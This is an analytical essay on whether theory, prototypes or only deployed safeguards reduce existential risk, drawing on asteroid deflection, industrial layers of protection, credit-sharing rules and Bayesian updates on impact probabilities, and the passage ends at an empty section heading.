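# Whether theory and prototypes reduce existential risk, or only deployed safeguards do

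## What it means to reduce an existential risk

Existential risk is the probability that humanity dies out, or that it permanently and drastically loses its potential. People try to lower it by publishing papers about particular dangers, testing devices, stockpiling supplies, running telescopes and negotiating treaties. Some of this work protects people directly. Much of it produces only knowledge, or a prototype that worked once, and it is an open question whether such work makes a catastrophe less likely.

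Asteroid defense shows why it is hard to say whether a risk has been reduced. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit (Associated Press, 2026, *Europe's Hera spacecraft begins close inspections of an asteroid rammed by NASA*). But the planetary scientist Nancy Chabot told a conference that "we don't have [another] Dart just lying around" (The Washington Times, 2026). China plans a test of its own, but as of August the mission was still at the study stage (Brown, 2026, *China has detailed a plan for its first asteroid-deflection test*). Humanity therefore knows how to move an asteroid but has no spacecraft ready to do it, and whether the world is safer than it was before 2022 depends partly on what "safer" means.

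### The definition, and the cases that fall short of it

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which describes an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to destroy its prospects drastically and permanently. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord more briefly defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction (quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis).

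Extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) also includes others, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, or a totalitarian regime that permanently controls the whole world. A disaster that killed most people would not qualify if the survivors' descendants recovered.

Few safeguards with a documented history addressed an existential risk. Bostrom charts disasters by how many people and generations they affect and how severely, and he places the thinning of the ozone layer outside the existential region. An asteroid about the size of Dimorphos is a regional danger. One such object, 2020 LD, would have dug a crater 3.5 kilometres wide and levelled buildings more than 20 kilometres away had it struck, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management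 of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). These smaller cases are still useful because the people involved left a record of who calculated what, how long the first working version took, and what it then took to protect whole populations. No such record exists for an averted extinction. Where success came from observing a partial failure and trying again, the lessons apply poorly to extinction risks, because nobody would be left to try again. Bostrom also expects most of the danger to come from new technologies, which humanity has no history of surviving.

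### Lower than it would otherwise have been

An action reduces an existential risk if it makes the catastrophe less likely than it would have been over the same period without that action. If new weapons raise the probability of catastrophe over a century from 10 to 12 percent, but it would have risen to 15 percent without a treaty, then the treaty reduced the risk by three percentage points even though the world became more dangerous. A safeguard can also reduce risk without ever being used, as a fire door does in a building that never burns.

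A safeguard reduces existential risk only if it causes the risk to fall. Governments tend to build shelters when they expect war, so news of a new shelter is evidence that war is more likely, even though the shelter doesn't cause war. Greaves describes two operations that separate evidence from causal effects. Conditioning means adding a piece of news to one's evidence and working out what to expect. Counterfactual imaging means supposing that an event happened and tracing only its consequences, without revising one's view of what led up to it, which makes it the right operation for judging a safeguard. Her example is a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent. When people discover this, their expectations for the future collapse, although the discovery itself does no further damage.

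### Chance and credence

Probability has two meanings, and an existential risk can have a different probability under each. Chance is how likely an event is given the state of the world, whatever anyone believes. Credence is how likely a person should think the event is, given their evidence.

*Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) gives the example of a householder who is about to drill into the wall of a 1970s house and wonders whether it contains asbestos. If one in three similar houses has asbestos, her credence that the wall contains it should be about a third. But the wall either contains asbestos or does not, so the chance that drilling will release fibres is close to one or close to zero. A clean laboratory test lowers her credence nearly to zero without changing the wall, whereas removing asbestos changes the chance itself. The test can also change the chance of harm,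 but only by affecting what she does next, such as deciding not to drill if it finds asbestos.

Some chances lie between zero and one. Greaves points out that a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads in the ordinary sense, even if physics fixes every toss in advance. In the same sense, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 carried a substantial chance of nuclear war, which President Kennedy put "somewhere between one out of three and even". Unlike a fair coin's odds, the odds of war can be changed by what people do. The chance that a particular asteroid will hit is close to zero or one long before astronomers know which, because its orbit largely settles the outcome.

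Bostrom defines existential risk as a credence, the probability that an ideally reasonable observer should assign to existential catastrophe on present evidence. That makes sense for decisions, which have to rely on the available evidence. Taken alone, though, the definition would count good news as reducing the risk, even if the actual chance of catastrophe stayed the same and nobody was any safer. In practice nobody can observe that chance directly, so a claim that some step reduces existential risk is an estimate, based on the evidence, of how far the step lowers the chance of catastrophe.

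Some philosophers doubt that risk is a matter of probability. Ebert and colleagues compare the orthodox probabilistic account with two rivals. On Duncan Pritchard's modal account, an event is risky if little about the world would have to change for it to happen. On the normic account, which Ebert and colleagues introduce, an event is risky if it would be fairly normal, in the sense of needing no special explanation. Pritchard imagines two bombs, each with odds of fourteen million to one against exploding. One goes off if six particular numbers come up in the lottery. The other goes off only if a series of absurd events occurs, including a hopeless horse winning the Grand National by ten furlongs. Pritchard finds the lottery bomb clearly riskier. When Ebert and colleagues put the two cases to 105 people, most judged the risks equal, though participants tended to prefer the bomb with the absurd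 trigger.

Their main objection to the modal account is that it counts anything that actually happens as maximally risky, so nobody can truly call a disaster low-risk without presupposing that it won't occur. The modal and normic accounts also share a problem with assessing safeguards, because both treat the risk that at least one of two disasters happens as equal to the higher of the two separate risks. A treaty that closed one of two equally easy routes to extinction would therefore leave the risk unchanged on either account, even though it might nearly halve the probability of extinction. Assessing how much a step contributes requires a measure that reflects partial progress, such as probability.

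Professional risk managers often use "risk" to mean probability multiplied by severity. If the severity is fixed at the loss of humanity's future, the risk is proportional to the probability.

### How danger accumulates

A probability of catastrophe means little without a stated time period. Hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe may occur, such as per month or per century, given that it has not yet occurred.

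To get from a hazard to a probability, cut the period into many short intervals. If the hazard is h, humanity comes through an interval of length Δt with a probability of about 1 − hΔt. It comes through the whole period only by coming through every interval, so these survival probabilities multiply. As the intervals shrink, the product approaches e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the period. The probability of catastrophe is what remains:

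P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of H = 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because December's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has occurred by the end of November. The gap widens over longer periods. Ten years at the same rate give H = 1.2 and a probability of about 70 percent.

The date a safeguard arrives therefore matters as much as its strength. A safeguard that halves this hazard lowers the year's probability from 11.3 to 5.8 percent if it is in place from 1 January, but only to 8.6 percent if it is in place from 1 July. If it arrives the following January, it does nothing for the year. The hazard may also vary over time. If most of it falls in a few weeks of crisis, a safeguard that is absent during those weeks leaves most of H in place. The hazard also goes back up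 if a safeguard lapses.

People usually don't know the hazard. Someone who thinks a monthly hazard of 0.02 and no danger at all are equally likely should put the probability of catastrophe within a year at about 10.7 percent, halfway between 21.3 percent and zero. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, a safeguard against it will not have reduced any risk. Until people know whether the danger is real, the safeguard's expected effect is the average over both possibilities.

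### Four steps from argument to protection

A safeguard is anything meant to prevent a catastrophe, stop it from spreading or help people survive it. It can develop from a first argument into actual protection through theoretical work, a prototype, standby capability and deployment.

Engineers already have a finer scale for a technology's progress. NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived it in 1974 with seven levels, and the agency adopted a nine-level version in the 1990s, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. In NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a technology is at level 1 when researchers have observed and reported the basic principles, and a peer-reviewed publication completes that level. Level 3 is proof of concept. At level 7 a prototype works in the real operating environment, at level 8 the finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has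 worked in an actual mission. The four steps match these levels only roughly.

| Step | What exists | Asteroid example | Nearest readiness levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical work | Arguments, calculations and models, which build or change nothing by themselves | An estimate of how far an impact would shift an orbit | 1, 2 and the analytical part of 3 |
| Prototype | A working version that shows a method works and protects nobody | DART | The experimental part of 3, up to 7 |
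| Standby capability | A safeguard that people could use at known notice but are not using | A finished spacecraft in storage, with a rocket available | 8 or 9, with a notice time that the scale leaves out |
| Deployment | A safeguard in operation where the danger would arise, at the scale needed | A spacecraft on its way to an asteroid that would otherwise hit | 9, with a degree of coverage that the scale leaves out |

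A standby capability is useful only if there is enough warning to deploy it. A stored spacecraft that needs three years to launch and reach its target can defend against an asteroid due in ten years, but not one due in two.

Scale matters in the same way for deployment. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. The Inspector General reports that by April 2025 NASA estimated it had found about 45 percent. Detection is deployed, since the telescopes are operating, but it has achieved only about half of what Congress asked for. In 2019 astronomers discovered an asteroid 60 to 130 metres across on the day it passed Earth, well inside the Moon's orbit, which was too late for any deflector to have helped, even one already built.

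Different versions of a safeguard can also be at different levels of readiness. NASA gives the example of a fuel cell that is already at level 9. If an engineer proposes a major improvement, the new idea starts at level 1 while the old design stays at level 9.

The readiness levels measure "just how mature a particular technology is", in the words of a NASA technologist, rather than how much protection it provides. Level 9 requires a successful operation in an actual mission, but not a second copy, a short launch time or any coverage of the places where danger might arise. NASA's example of a level 9 technology is the set of fuel cells on the space shuttle, which last flew in 2011. DART fits level 7, as a prototype that worked in space, and arguably level 9, because the spacecraft flew its own mission and hit its target. At either level, no spacecraft is waiting to be sent to an asteroid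 found tomorrow.

NASA's scale also has no place for work that never becomes a technology, such as a calculation that persuades governments to ban a chemical. Bostrom suggests that funding analysis of existential risks and possible remedies is perhaps the most cost-effective way to reduce those risks today. If he is right, the gap is serious, because work at the bottom of the scale, or off it, can lower the probability of extinction more per dollar than finished hardware does.

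## The argument that only deployment counts

Bostrom's suggestion that research may be the cheapest way to lower existential risk has no place in the deployment-only view, the position that nothing short of a safeguard in operation reduces the risk. The argument for that view has three premises:

1. A risk falls only when the chance of the catastrophe falls.
2. That chance falls only when something able to interrupt the catastrophe is in place.
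3. Theoretical work and prototypes interrupt nothing.

If all three are true, theory and prototypes do not reduce risk, so DART's impact with Dimorphos made nobody safer. This version of the argument is reconstructed from shorter remarks by people who work on particular dangers, most of whom were making a narrower point.

The closest remarks come from chemical engineering. In *Are Your Credits Worthy?*, Lay, Long and colleagues (2012), staff at OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, use an industry definition of a safeguard as something that would probably "interrupt the chain of events" between a first fault and an accident, or make the accident less severe. Maintenance programmes and ordinary training do not qualify, because they keep a process within its normal range but do nothing once it has left that range. At one plant, a reactor's main cooling failed, and the employer tried the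 emergency cooling system but found it disconnected. Minutes later the reactor exploded and killed four workers. At another site, operators tested the shutoff valves on a chlorine railcar every day by pressing a button, but never checked that the valves closed. When a hose failed, corrosion kept the valves open and the chlorine escaped.

Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, apply the same standard to a calculation. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which Bridges and Dowell helped originate, an engineer estimates how often a fault will occur and multiplies that by the probability that each independent layer of protection fails when the plant needs it. A layer that fails one time in a hundred makes the accident a hundred times rarer. But the engineer may count a layer only if the plant maintains it well enough to perform as claimed.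 Several companies checked their pressure relief valves and found that the valves failed between one time in 1,000 and one in 50. The chance that somebody had left a second valve on the same pipe shut but tagged as open was between one in 100 and one in 25. The committee writing the industry's guidelines therefore told plants with such pipework to assume that relief fails one time in ten until they could show otherwise.

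Public health has a slogan for much the same thought, which Orenstein (2019) uses as the title of a memoir about a career spent getting vaccines to people, *Vaccines don’t save lives. Vaccinations save lives*. Nancy Chabot, who led the DART mission, made a similar point about 2024 YR4, an asteroid that for a while in 2025 seemed to have a 3.2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. She said that if it had been on course to hit, "we would not have any way to go and deflect it actively right now", according to The Washington Times.

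All of these remarks are about protection at the present moment. An engineer deciding whether a plant is safe to run today is right to ignore a valve that is still being designed. But the same engineers don't conclude that only equipment like valves prevents accidents. Bridges and colleagues expect "tremendous gains in loss prevention" at companies whose staff report and investigate near misses, and they complain that industry records about two near misses for every accident when it should record 20 to 100. A near-miss report can't interrupt an accident itself, but it prevents accidents through what people at the plant do after reading it.

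### Today's chance of a catastrophe in 2060

The premise that a risk falls only when the chance of the catastrophe falls is true by definition. Theory and prototypes also do not prevent a catastrophe by themselves. A paper on asteroid deflection does not deflect anything, and the DART test spacecraft hit an asteroid that threatened nobody.

The premise that the chance of a catastrophe falls only when something able to interrupt it is in place is ambiguous about time. The chance of a catastrophe this year depends on what is in place this year, but today's chance of a catastrophe in 2060 depends on what will be in place then, which people can affect now. If a calculation published this year makes it more likely that a working safeguard will exist in 2060, it lowers today's chance of a catastrophe in that year, even if nobody builds the safeguard for decades.

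The premise is roughly true of the hazard at a given moment, since a safeguard that doesn't exist yet cannot lower this month's hazard. But existential risk is usually a probability over a century or longer, and most of the hazard in that total lies in the future. The argument needs the premise to hold for the whole period, but it holds only until the safeguard is deployed.

The asteroid case has the same structure. Chabot's "right now" was accurate, but 2024 YR4 would not have arrived until 2032. Whether anyone could have deflected it depended on what space agencies could build and launch in about seven years. That depended a good deal on whether they had deflected an asteroid before.

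Deployed safeguards, like research, work by changing probabilities. A relief valve makes an explosion less likely if the pressure rises, provided nobody has shut the pipe and the spring has not corroded. Most relief valves do nothing on most days. A defender of the view could still say that the safeguard of 2060 reduces the risk, while the research merely makes that safeguard more likely. But if making a good outcome more likely is enough for the valve to count, it is hard to see why it should not be enough for the research that led to the valve. The research differs in degree, since there are more steps between it and the explosion and its effect will usually be smaller and less certain.

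The premise also overlooks catastrophes that never start because somebody decides not to create the danger. No device interrupts a weapon that nobody builds.

The expected-contribution view remains after these objections. It holds that a step reduces risk now to the extent that it makes timely, effective protection more likely. On this view, a paper that doesn't affect what anyone later does has reduced no risk, and a false proof that some danger is harmless increases risk.

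### How much a change in the odds is worth

A short formula gives the size of the contribution:

risk = h(1 − e·d)

Here h is the unprotected risk, the probability of catastrophe over the whole period if nobody deploys the safeguard (earlier, h was a hazard per month). e is the share of the unprotected risk that the safeguard removes once deployed, and d is the probability that it is deployed in time.

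The formula averages the risk over two futures. With probability d, the safeguard is in place and the risk is h(1 − e). With probability 1 − d, it is absent and the risk is h. The weighted average is d·h(1 − e) + (1 − d)·h, which simplifies to h(1 − e·d).

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe without the safeguard, h, is 1 percent, that the safeguard would remove half of it, and that a research programme raises the probability of deployment in time from 0.2 to 0.3. Before the research, the risk is 1% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.90%. Afterwards, it is 1% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.85%. The programme has lowered the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 2,000 without deploying anything. Certain deployment would have reduced it from 0.90 percent to 0.50 percent, a drop eight times as large.

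However, a small increase in risk-taking can cancel this gain. Research that makes people expect a safeguard may lead them to take more risk, which raises h. If h rises from 1 percent to 1.06 percent, the risk after the research is 1.06% × 0.85 = 0.901%, and the whole benefit is gone. A relative increase of about 6 percent is enough because the extra danger is present in every future, whereas the research produces a safeguard that would otherwise be missing in only one future in ten, and even there it removes only half the risk. In seven futures out of ten, the safeguard never arrives, and people have taken the extra risk without the protection they expected.

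With certain deployment, h would have to rise by 80 percent to bring the risk back to 0.90 percent. So the deployment-only view is right that protection people only expect is far easier to offset than protection they already have. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* raises the same possibility about artificial intelligence, that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk because selfish developers who value their own survival would then take riskier gambles.

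The formula also assumes that deployment is equally likely whether the danger is large or small. Suppose instead that two cases are equally likely, a sudden danger with an unprotected risk of 1.6 percent and a slow one with 0.4 percent. The average is still 1 percent. If the research helps only with the slow danger, because the sudden one leaves no time to build anything, it might raise d from 0.2 to 0.4 in the slow case and leave it at 0.2 in the sudden one. The average rise in d is still 0.1, but the risk falls by only 0.02 percentage points instead of 0.05. Research that helped most with the worse danger would reduce the risk by more than the formula suggests.

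### Unused prototypes, duplicated work and money spent early

Arguments about how large d is and what else the money could do support concentrating on deployment better than the argument from premises does.

One argument for counting only deployment is that most prototypes never protect anyone. That may well be true, and it is a reason to estimate a small increase in d, but not zero. If one prototype in fifty leads to a safeguard that would not otherwise have existed, each raises d by 0.02 on average, and with the other figures as before, each lowers the risk by one chance in 10,000. The other forty-nine will look like waste, and Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, observes that it is hard to ask people to spend twenty years of their lives on work that will very likely look pointless afterwards. He was writing about dangers that probably won't come soon, and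 he expected this reluctance to leave such work short of people even where it is worth doing.

The reply does have force against inventors who assume their own prototype will be the one in fifty that gets deployed. A sound estimate of its chances would be based on how often comparable prototypes have been deployed, but there are hardly any comparable cases for extinction-scale dangers.

Another objection is that somebody else would have done the work. Research often brings forward a discovery that others would have made later, and its value is then the time gained. Suppose that a danger is equally likely to arrive in any of the next forty years, and that a team makes a safeguard available two years earlier. Those two years cover one-twentieth of the possible arrival dates, so d rises by 0.05 and the risk, on the earlier figures, falls by 0.025 percentage points. A team that credits itself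 with the entire safeguard overstates its effect many times over, but it still has some effect unless another team would have finished at the same time.

In practice the strongest objection is that money spent on a prototype can't be spent on building, stocking or maintaining something that already works. This bears on what to fund next but leaves open whether research reduces risk at all. In the formula, starting from a safeguard strength of e = 0.5 and a deployment probability of d = 0.2, raising the probability of deployment by 0.1 lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points. Raising the strength by 0.1 lowers it by only 0.02 percentage points, because a better safeguard helps only if it is deployed. If a finished design lacks a factory, the factory should come before further research, but money for deployment is of no use until someone has a design that works.

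### Credit when every step is necessary

People who accept that research reduces risk still disagree about how much of the reduction to credit to it. Vaccines are an example. Olshansky and Hayflick (2017), in *The Role of the WI-38 Cell Strain in Saving Lives*, estimate that vaccines made with one laboratory strain of human cells averted or treated 4.5 billion cases of disease worldwide. They hold disease rates constant from 1960 to 2015, so they do not allow for vaccines that others might have made with different cells. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* estimates that fifty years of the international immunisation programme saved 154 million lives, with measles vaccination contributing most. The cell strain estimate also includes measles. Both calculations may be reasonable, but adding their benefits together would count many of the same children twice.

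The same thing happens with theory, prototype and deployment. Suppose that together they lower a risk by 0.6 percentage points, and that without any one of them there would be no reduction. Counterfactual credit is the difference between the world with a contribution and the world without it, so each step gets credit for the full 0.6 points. Each credit is correct on its own, but adding them gives 1.8 points, three times the actual reduction.

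Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, prefers a rule from cooperative game theory whose shares always sum to the total. A contributor's Shapley value is the gain from adding that contributor, averaged over every order in which the contributors could have joined. If a safeguard needs three steps, they can arrive in six orders, and the last step to arrive produces the whole gain because it completes the safeguard. Each step comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the total.

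The results change if two research teams could each have supplied the theory and one builder turns it into a working safeguard:

| Who contributed to a reduction of 0.6 points | Counterfactual credit | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, prototype and deployment, all necessary | 0.6 each, 1.8 in total | 0.2 each, 0.6 in total |
| Two interchangeable research teams and one builder | Builder 0.6, each team 0 | Builder 0.4, each team 0.1 |

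Sempere's example of interchangeable contributors is Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. Assigning credit counterfactually has the odd result that neither gets any for inventing calculus.

He also gives the example of a government that builds a vaccination system few people use, and a charity that then sends out reminders, which bring people in. The extra vaccinations depended on both, but we may be tempted to give all the credit to whichever came last. That is the charity here, but it would be the government if the charity had been ready first. Crediting deployment with the whole reduction in risk gives in to the same temptation, since deployment merely comes last.

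Shares of credit that sum to the total can still lead to bad decisions. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Carter reprints two of his cases in *Dilemmas*. In the first, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and the weight of four people on a platform will raise the lift. A rescuer could join three others there, or go elsewhere and save ten people alone, in which case a fifth person will take her place. If all five stand on the platform, her equal share is twenty lives, which is more than ten. But the miners will live whether or not she joins, so she should save the ten. In the second case there is no fifth person, all four rescuers are necessary, and she could save fifty others by leaving. Her equal share of the hundred is only twenty-five, so comparing shares favors leaving, but if she leaves, the hundred die. Shapley values give the same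 shares in both cases, so choosing by them leads to the same wrong decisions.

In Sempere's counterexample, twenty people can each either be an indispensable part of a joint project worth 100 or do something alone worth 10. If each pursues counterfactual credit, all twenty join the project because each can claim 100, and they produce 100 in total instead of the 200 they would have produced alone. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) answers a four-person version by asking what the others would really do. Under correct counterfactual reasoning, a person should refuse to join if that would lead the others to give up the joint project and work alone, since the total would then be higher, but should join if the others will join regardless.

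That answer is correct for each person but does not get a group out of a bad arrangement. Once nineteen people have committed to the project, the twentieth does best to join, and the group's total is 100. Choosing by Shapley value would not help if people left one at a time, because a twentieth person who left for a larger share would reduce the total from 100 to 10. To do better, they have to agree on a plan together, whichever way they divide credit.

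Shapley shares also depend on how one counts the contributors. In Sempere's numerical version of the vaccination case, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as a single body, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten necessary agencies, even though the charity does the same thing in both cases. Similarly, dividing deployment into funding, manufacture, licensing and delivery would cut theory's share from a third to a sixth.

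The debate after Parfit has mostly concerned people whose contributions are redundant. Parfit thought that an act could be wrong because of what a group does together, even if the single act changes nothing, as when two people each fire a fatal shot at the same victim. Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter?*, argues that Parfit gives conflicting answers on whether taking part matters when it makes no difference. Eggleston notes that American courts have held each of two such wrongdoers liable for the whole harm, so shares of legal responsibility need not sum to 100 percent. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports that the philosopher Frank Jackson thinks a consequentialist makes no mistake by considering only the effects of each act, and it defends a reading on which Parfit's claim is substantial. In safeguards research, a scientist deciding whether to become the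 third person on a problem should ask what a third person adds, while a government deciding whether to fund the field should ask what would happen if all three stopped.

Separating the question of who deserves credit from the question of what to do resolves much of the disagreement. The 2026 essay criticized the philosopher Leif Wenar, who had asked whether a donor who pays for a bed net deserves all the credit for saving a child, when others invented the net and the child's mother chose to use it. A reader commented that Wenar was asking how to share credit fairly, while Parfit's test is for choosing what to do. A prize committee has reason to want shares of credit that sum to the total, but someone deciding what to do next needs to know the action's marginal value, which is the difference it makes given what others have done and are likely to do.

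Extra effort usually adds the most value at the step least likely to succeed. Suppose that a theory has a 0.9 probability of being right, that a prototype based on it will then work with probability 0.8, and that someone will then deploy it in time with probability 0.3. The probability that all three happen is 0.216. Raising the first probability by 0.05 adds 0.012 to that total, while raising the last by 0.05 adds 0.036, three times as much. For a danger with good theory and a tested prototype, then, "only deployment counts" is a decent rule of thumb for spending the next dollar, but it is false if it means that the research behind the theory didn't count.

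Marginal reasoning has its own weakness with safeguards that are useless until complete. A Lifeboat Foundation blog post points out that many measures are all or nothing, such as the infrastructure to divert an asteroid. Measured by protection delivered, only the last tenth of a deflection system has any value. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) makes a related criticism of charity assessment, which it says relies on an assumption about the size of benefits that is false in many contexts. Counting changes in d largely avoids this problem, because each completed part can make the finished system more likely, but it requires a judgement about whether anyone will pay for the rest.

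### When to do the work

The value of research also depends on when people do it. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group, Ord argued that much specific research on a risk should wait because people are nearsighted about the future. Someone who spends a decade on one danger may learn that another was worse, that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

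The early work Ord favours is finding out which problems to work on, building skills and organisations, and recruiting people. An hour of recruitment might produce a hundred hours of later work. These activities are further from a finished safeguard than research on particular dangers is, so his argument does not endorse waiting for deployment. He also allows for some early research on particular dangers, to learn whether they are credible and to attract serious scientists.

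Ord's remaining reason for starting early is "serial depth". Some work has to happen in sequence, as a builder has to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, and adding people cannot speed it up much. Ord was least certain about this factor and noted that examples from business suggest a lead time of a couple of years at most. Safeguards that have to go through theory, prototype and mass production may take much longer.

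Cotton-Barratt's paper is partly a reply. Only people working now can address a danger that comes early, whereas a later danger will receive many more years of work. He assumes that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the total work, so an extra unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work the problem will receive before the deadline. An extra year of work is therefore worth ten times as much on a problem that will get ten years of work as on one that will get a hundred.

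He applied this to safety work for artificial intelligence, comparing a scenario in which human-level systems arrive within twenty years with one in which they arrive in the fifty years after that. The value of extra work is the probability of facing the problem multiplied by the probability that the extra work solves it. The median estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were that the early scenario was only 0.22 times as likely as the later one, but that present work on it was 1.5 times as well targeted and that the later problem would receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by this estimate work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable.

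A second model, which assumed that work done now attracts more work in proportion, reversed the result and made work on the later scenario about 50% more valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two. The estimates came from a handful of people and varied enough that using a different person's numbers could change the conclusion. The models are therefore better evidence for putting some effort into both kinds of work than for putting most of it into either. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* also recommends spreading effort across time horizons, because asteroid risk is roughly even over time while much of the danger from climate change comes later. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord likewise argues for planning a portfolio of work around deep uncertainty about when artificial intelligence will transform the world.

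Suppose a safeguard takes twenty years to go from first theory to deployment, and the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next forty. Starting now gives a 50% chance of finishing in time. Waiting ten years cuts that to 25%, because the safeguard wouldn't be ready until year thirty. The delay is worthwhile only if what people learn in those ten years more than doubles their chance of building the right safeguard.

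## Finding out how large a danger is

Much early work on a danger is measurement. When the estimate is lower than people feared, officials often announce that the risk has fallen. The asteroid 2024 YR4, which Nancy Chabot said nobody could have deflected, is a good case for testing that claim because astronomers published their estimates as they went.

A telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It is about 60 metres across, and early estimates of its orbit allowed for a collision with Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) records a probability of 3.1 percent on 18 February 2025, the highest NASA had given for an object that large. New observations lowered the probability to 1.5 percent the next day, to 0.28 percent the day after, and soon to 0.004 percent.

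Over the same days the probability of a collision with the Moon rose from 0.8 to 1.7 percent. EarthSky's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 won't hit the moon after all* gives later figures of 3.8 percent in April and 4.3 percent in June. By then the asteroid was too faint for telescopes on the ground, and astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to see it again. But the James Webb Space Telescope observed it on 18 and 26 February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) uses those images to calculate that it will pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800.

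The European Space Agency announced in *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* that the risk "has been eliminated". NASA (2026) more carefully attributed the update to better precision "rather than a shift in its orbital path". Nobody had deflected the asteroid, so if it was on course in February 2026 to miss the Moon, it was also on course to miss in June 2025, when the estimated probability of impact was 4.3 percent. The update reduced credence in an impact to zero, but the actual chance had been close to zero throughout.

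The asteroid Apophis is an earlier and clearer example. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) reports that in late 2004 the estimated probability that Apophis, about 375 metres across, would hit Earth reached almost 3 percent. A few days later astronomers found the asteroid in archived images taken three months before its discovery, and those images ruled out the impact.

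### Where the 4.3 percent came from

De Wit and colleagues describe the asteroid's position in 2032 with a single coordinate, which depends mostly on how early or late it arrives. The asteroid would hit the Moon if the coordinate fell between −260,500 and −257,870 kilometres, a band about 2,600 kilometres wide. The 2025 orbit gave a coordinate of −269,000 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 23,000. The probability of impact is about 4 percent, which is the share of a bell curve with that centre and spread that lies inside the band.

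The Webb images moved the estimate to −280,610 kilometres and reduced the standard deviation to 720 kilometres. The nearest edge of the band is now about 28 standard deviations away. The asteroid's position was unsurprising, only half a standard deviation from where the old orbit had predicted.

The same curve explains why the odds of an impact often rise before they collapse. If better data had halved the uncertainty without moving the centre, the band would have held about 6.3 percent of the area, because a narrower curve is taller near its middle. Cutting the uncertainty to a tenth would have put the band far out in the tail, where it would have held about 0.01 percent of the area. So the estimate can rise by half before falling towards zero, even though the asteroid was always going to miss. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) calls this rise and fall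 a well understood pattern.

### Why observation cannot lower credence on average

Observing an asteroid does not reliably reduce the danger, or even our estimate of it, though someone who has watched several of these alarms might conclude that it does.

Before the Webb observations, a person who accepted the 4.3 percent figure should have given a decisive measurement a 95.7 percent chance of showing a miss, which would lower their credence in a hit to zero, and a 4.3 percent chance of showing a hit, which would raise it to 100 percent. Their expected credence after the measurement was therefore 0.957 × 0 + 0.043 × 100 = 4.3 percent, the same as before.

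The result holds for indecisive measurements too. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, derive it in one line from the law of total probability. Take each result a measurement might give, multiply the credence it would produce by the probability of getting that result, and add up the products:

Σ P(impact | result) × P(result) = P(impact)

They also work through an example in which an analyst wonders whether a process succeeds exactly half the time or at some unknown rate. The analyst starts with equal credence in both, and five successes in a row raise the credence in an unknown rate to 0.84. A sixth success, which has a probability of 0.80, would raise it to 0.90, and a failure would lower it to 0.60. The average credence after the sixth trial is therefore 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.84, so the analyst expects to learn something but can't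 expect the credence to rise or fall on average.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves that any spread of later credences that averages to the present one can come from some possible piece of evidence. An agency commissioning a safety study can therefore choose a test that will very probably reassure everybody, as long as the improbable result would be alarming enough to balance it. Such a test leaves the expected credence in the danger unchanged, even though good news is very likely.

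*How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) describes the usual pattern, in which the estimated probability of an impact often increases at first and then drops to zero or nearly so. This pattern is consistent with a 3.1 percent estimate, which already implies that about 97 in 100 such alarms will end that way. In the other three, the probability rises to certainty, which keeps the average at 3.1 percent. If asteroids with a 3.1 percent estimate in fact hit far less often than that, the published estimates are too high, and people should lower their credence now without waiting for more telescope observations.

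The rule also limits how often a risk estimate should rise. An asteroid with an estimated 1 percent chance of impact should later reach 3.1 percent no more than about one time in three, since otherwise the average later estimate would exceed 1 percent.

All of this assumes that people's credences obey the laws of probability. A measurement may well calm someone who has exaggerated a danger, but that corrects their error without changing the danger.

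### When somebody can act on the answer

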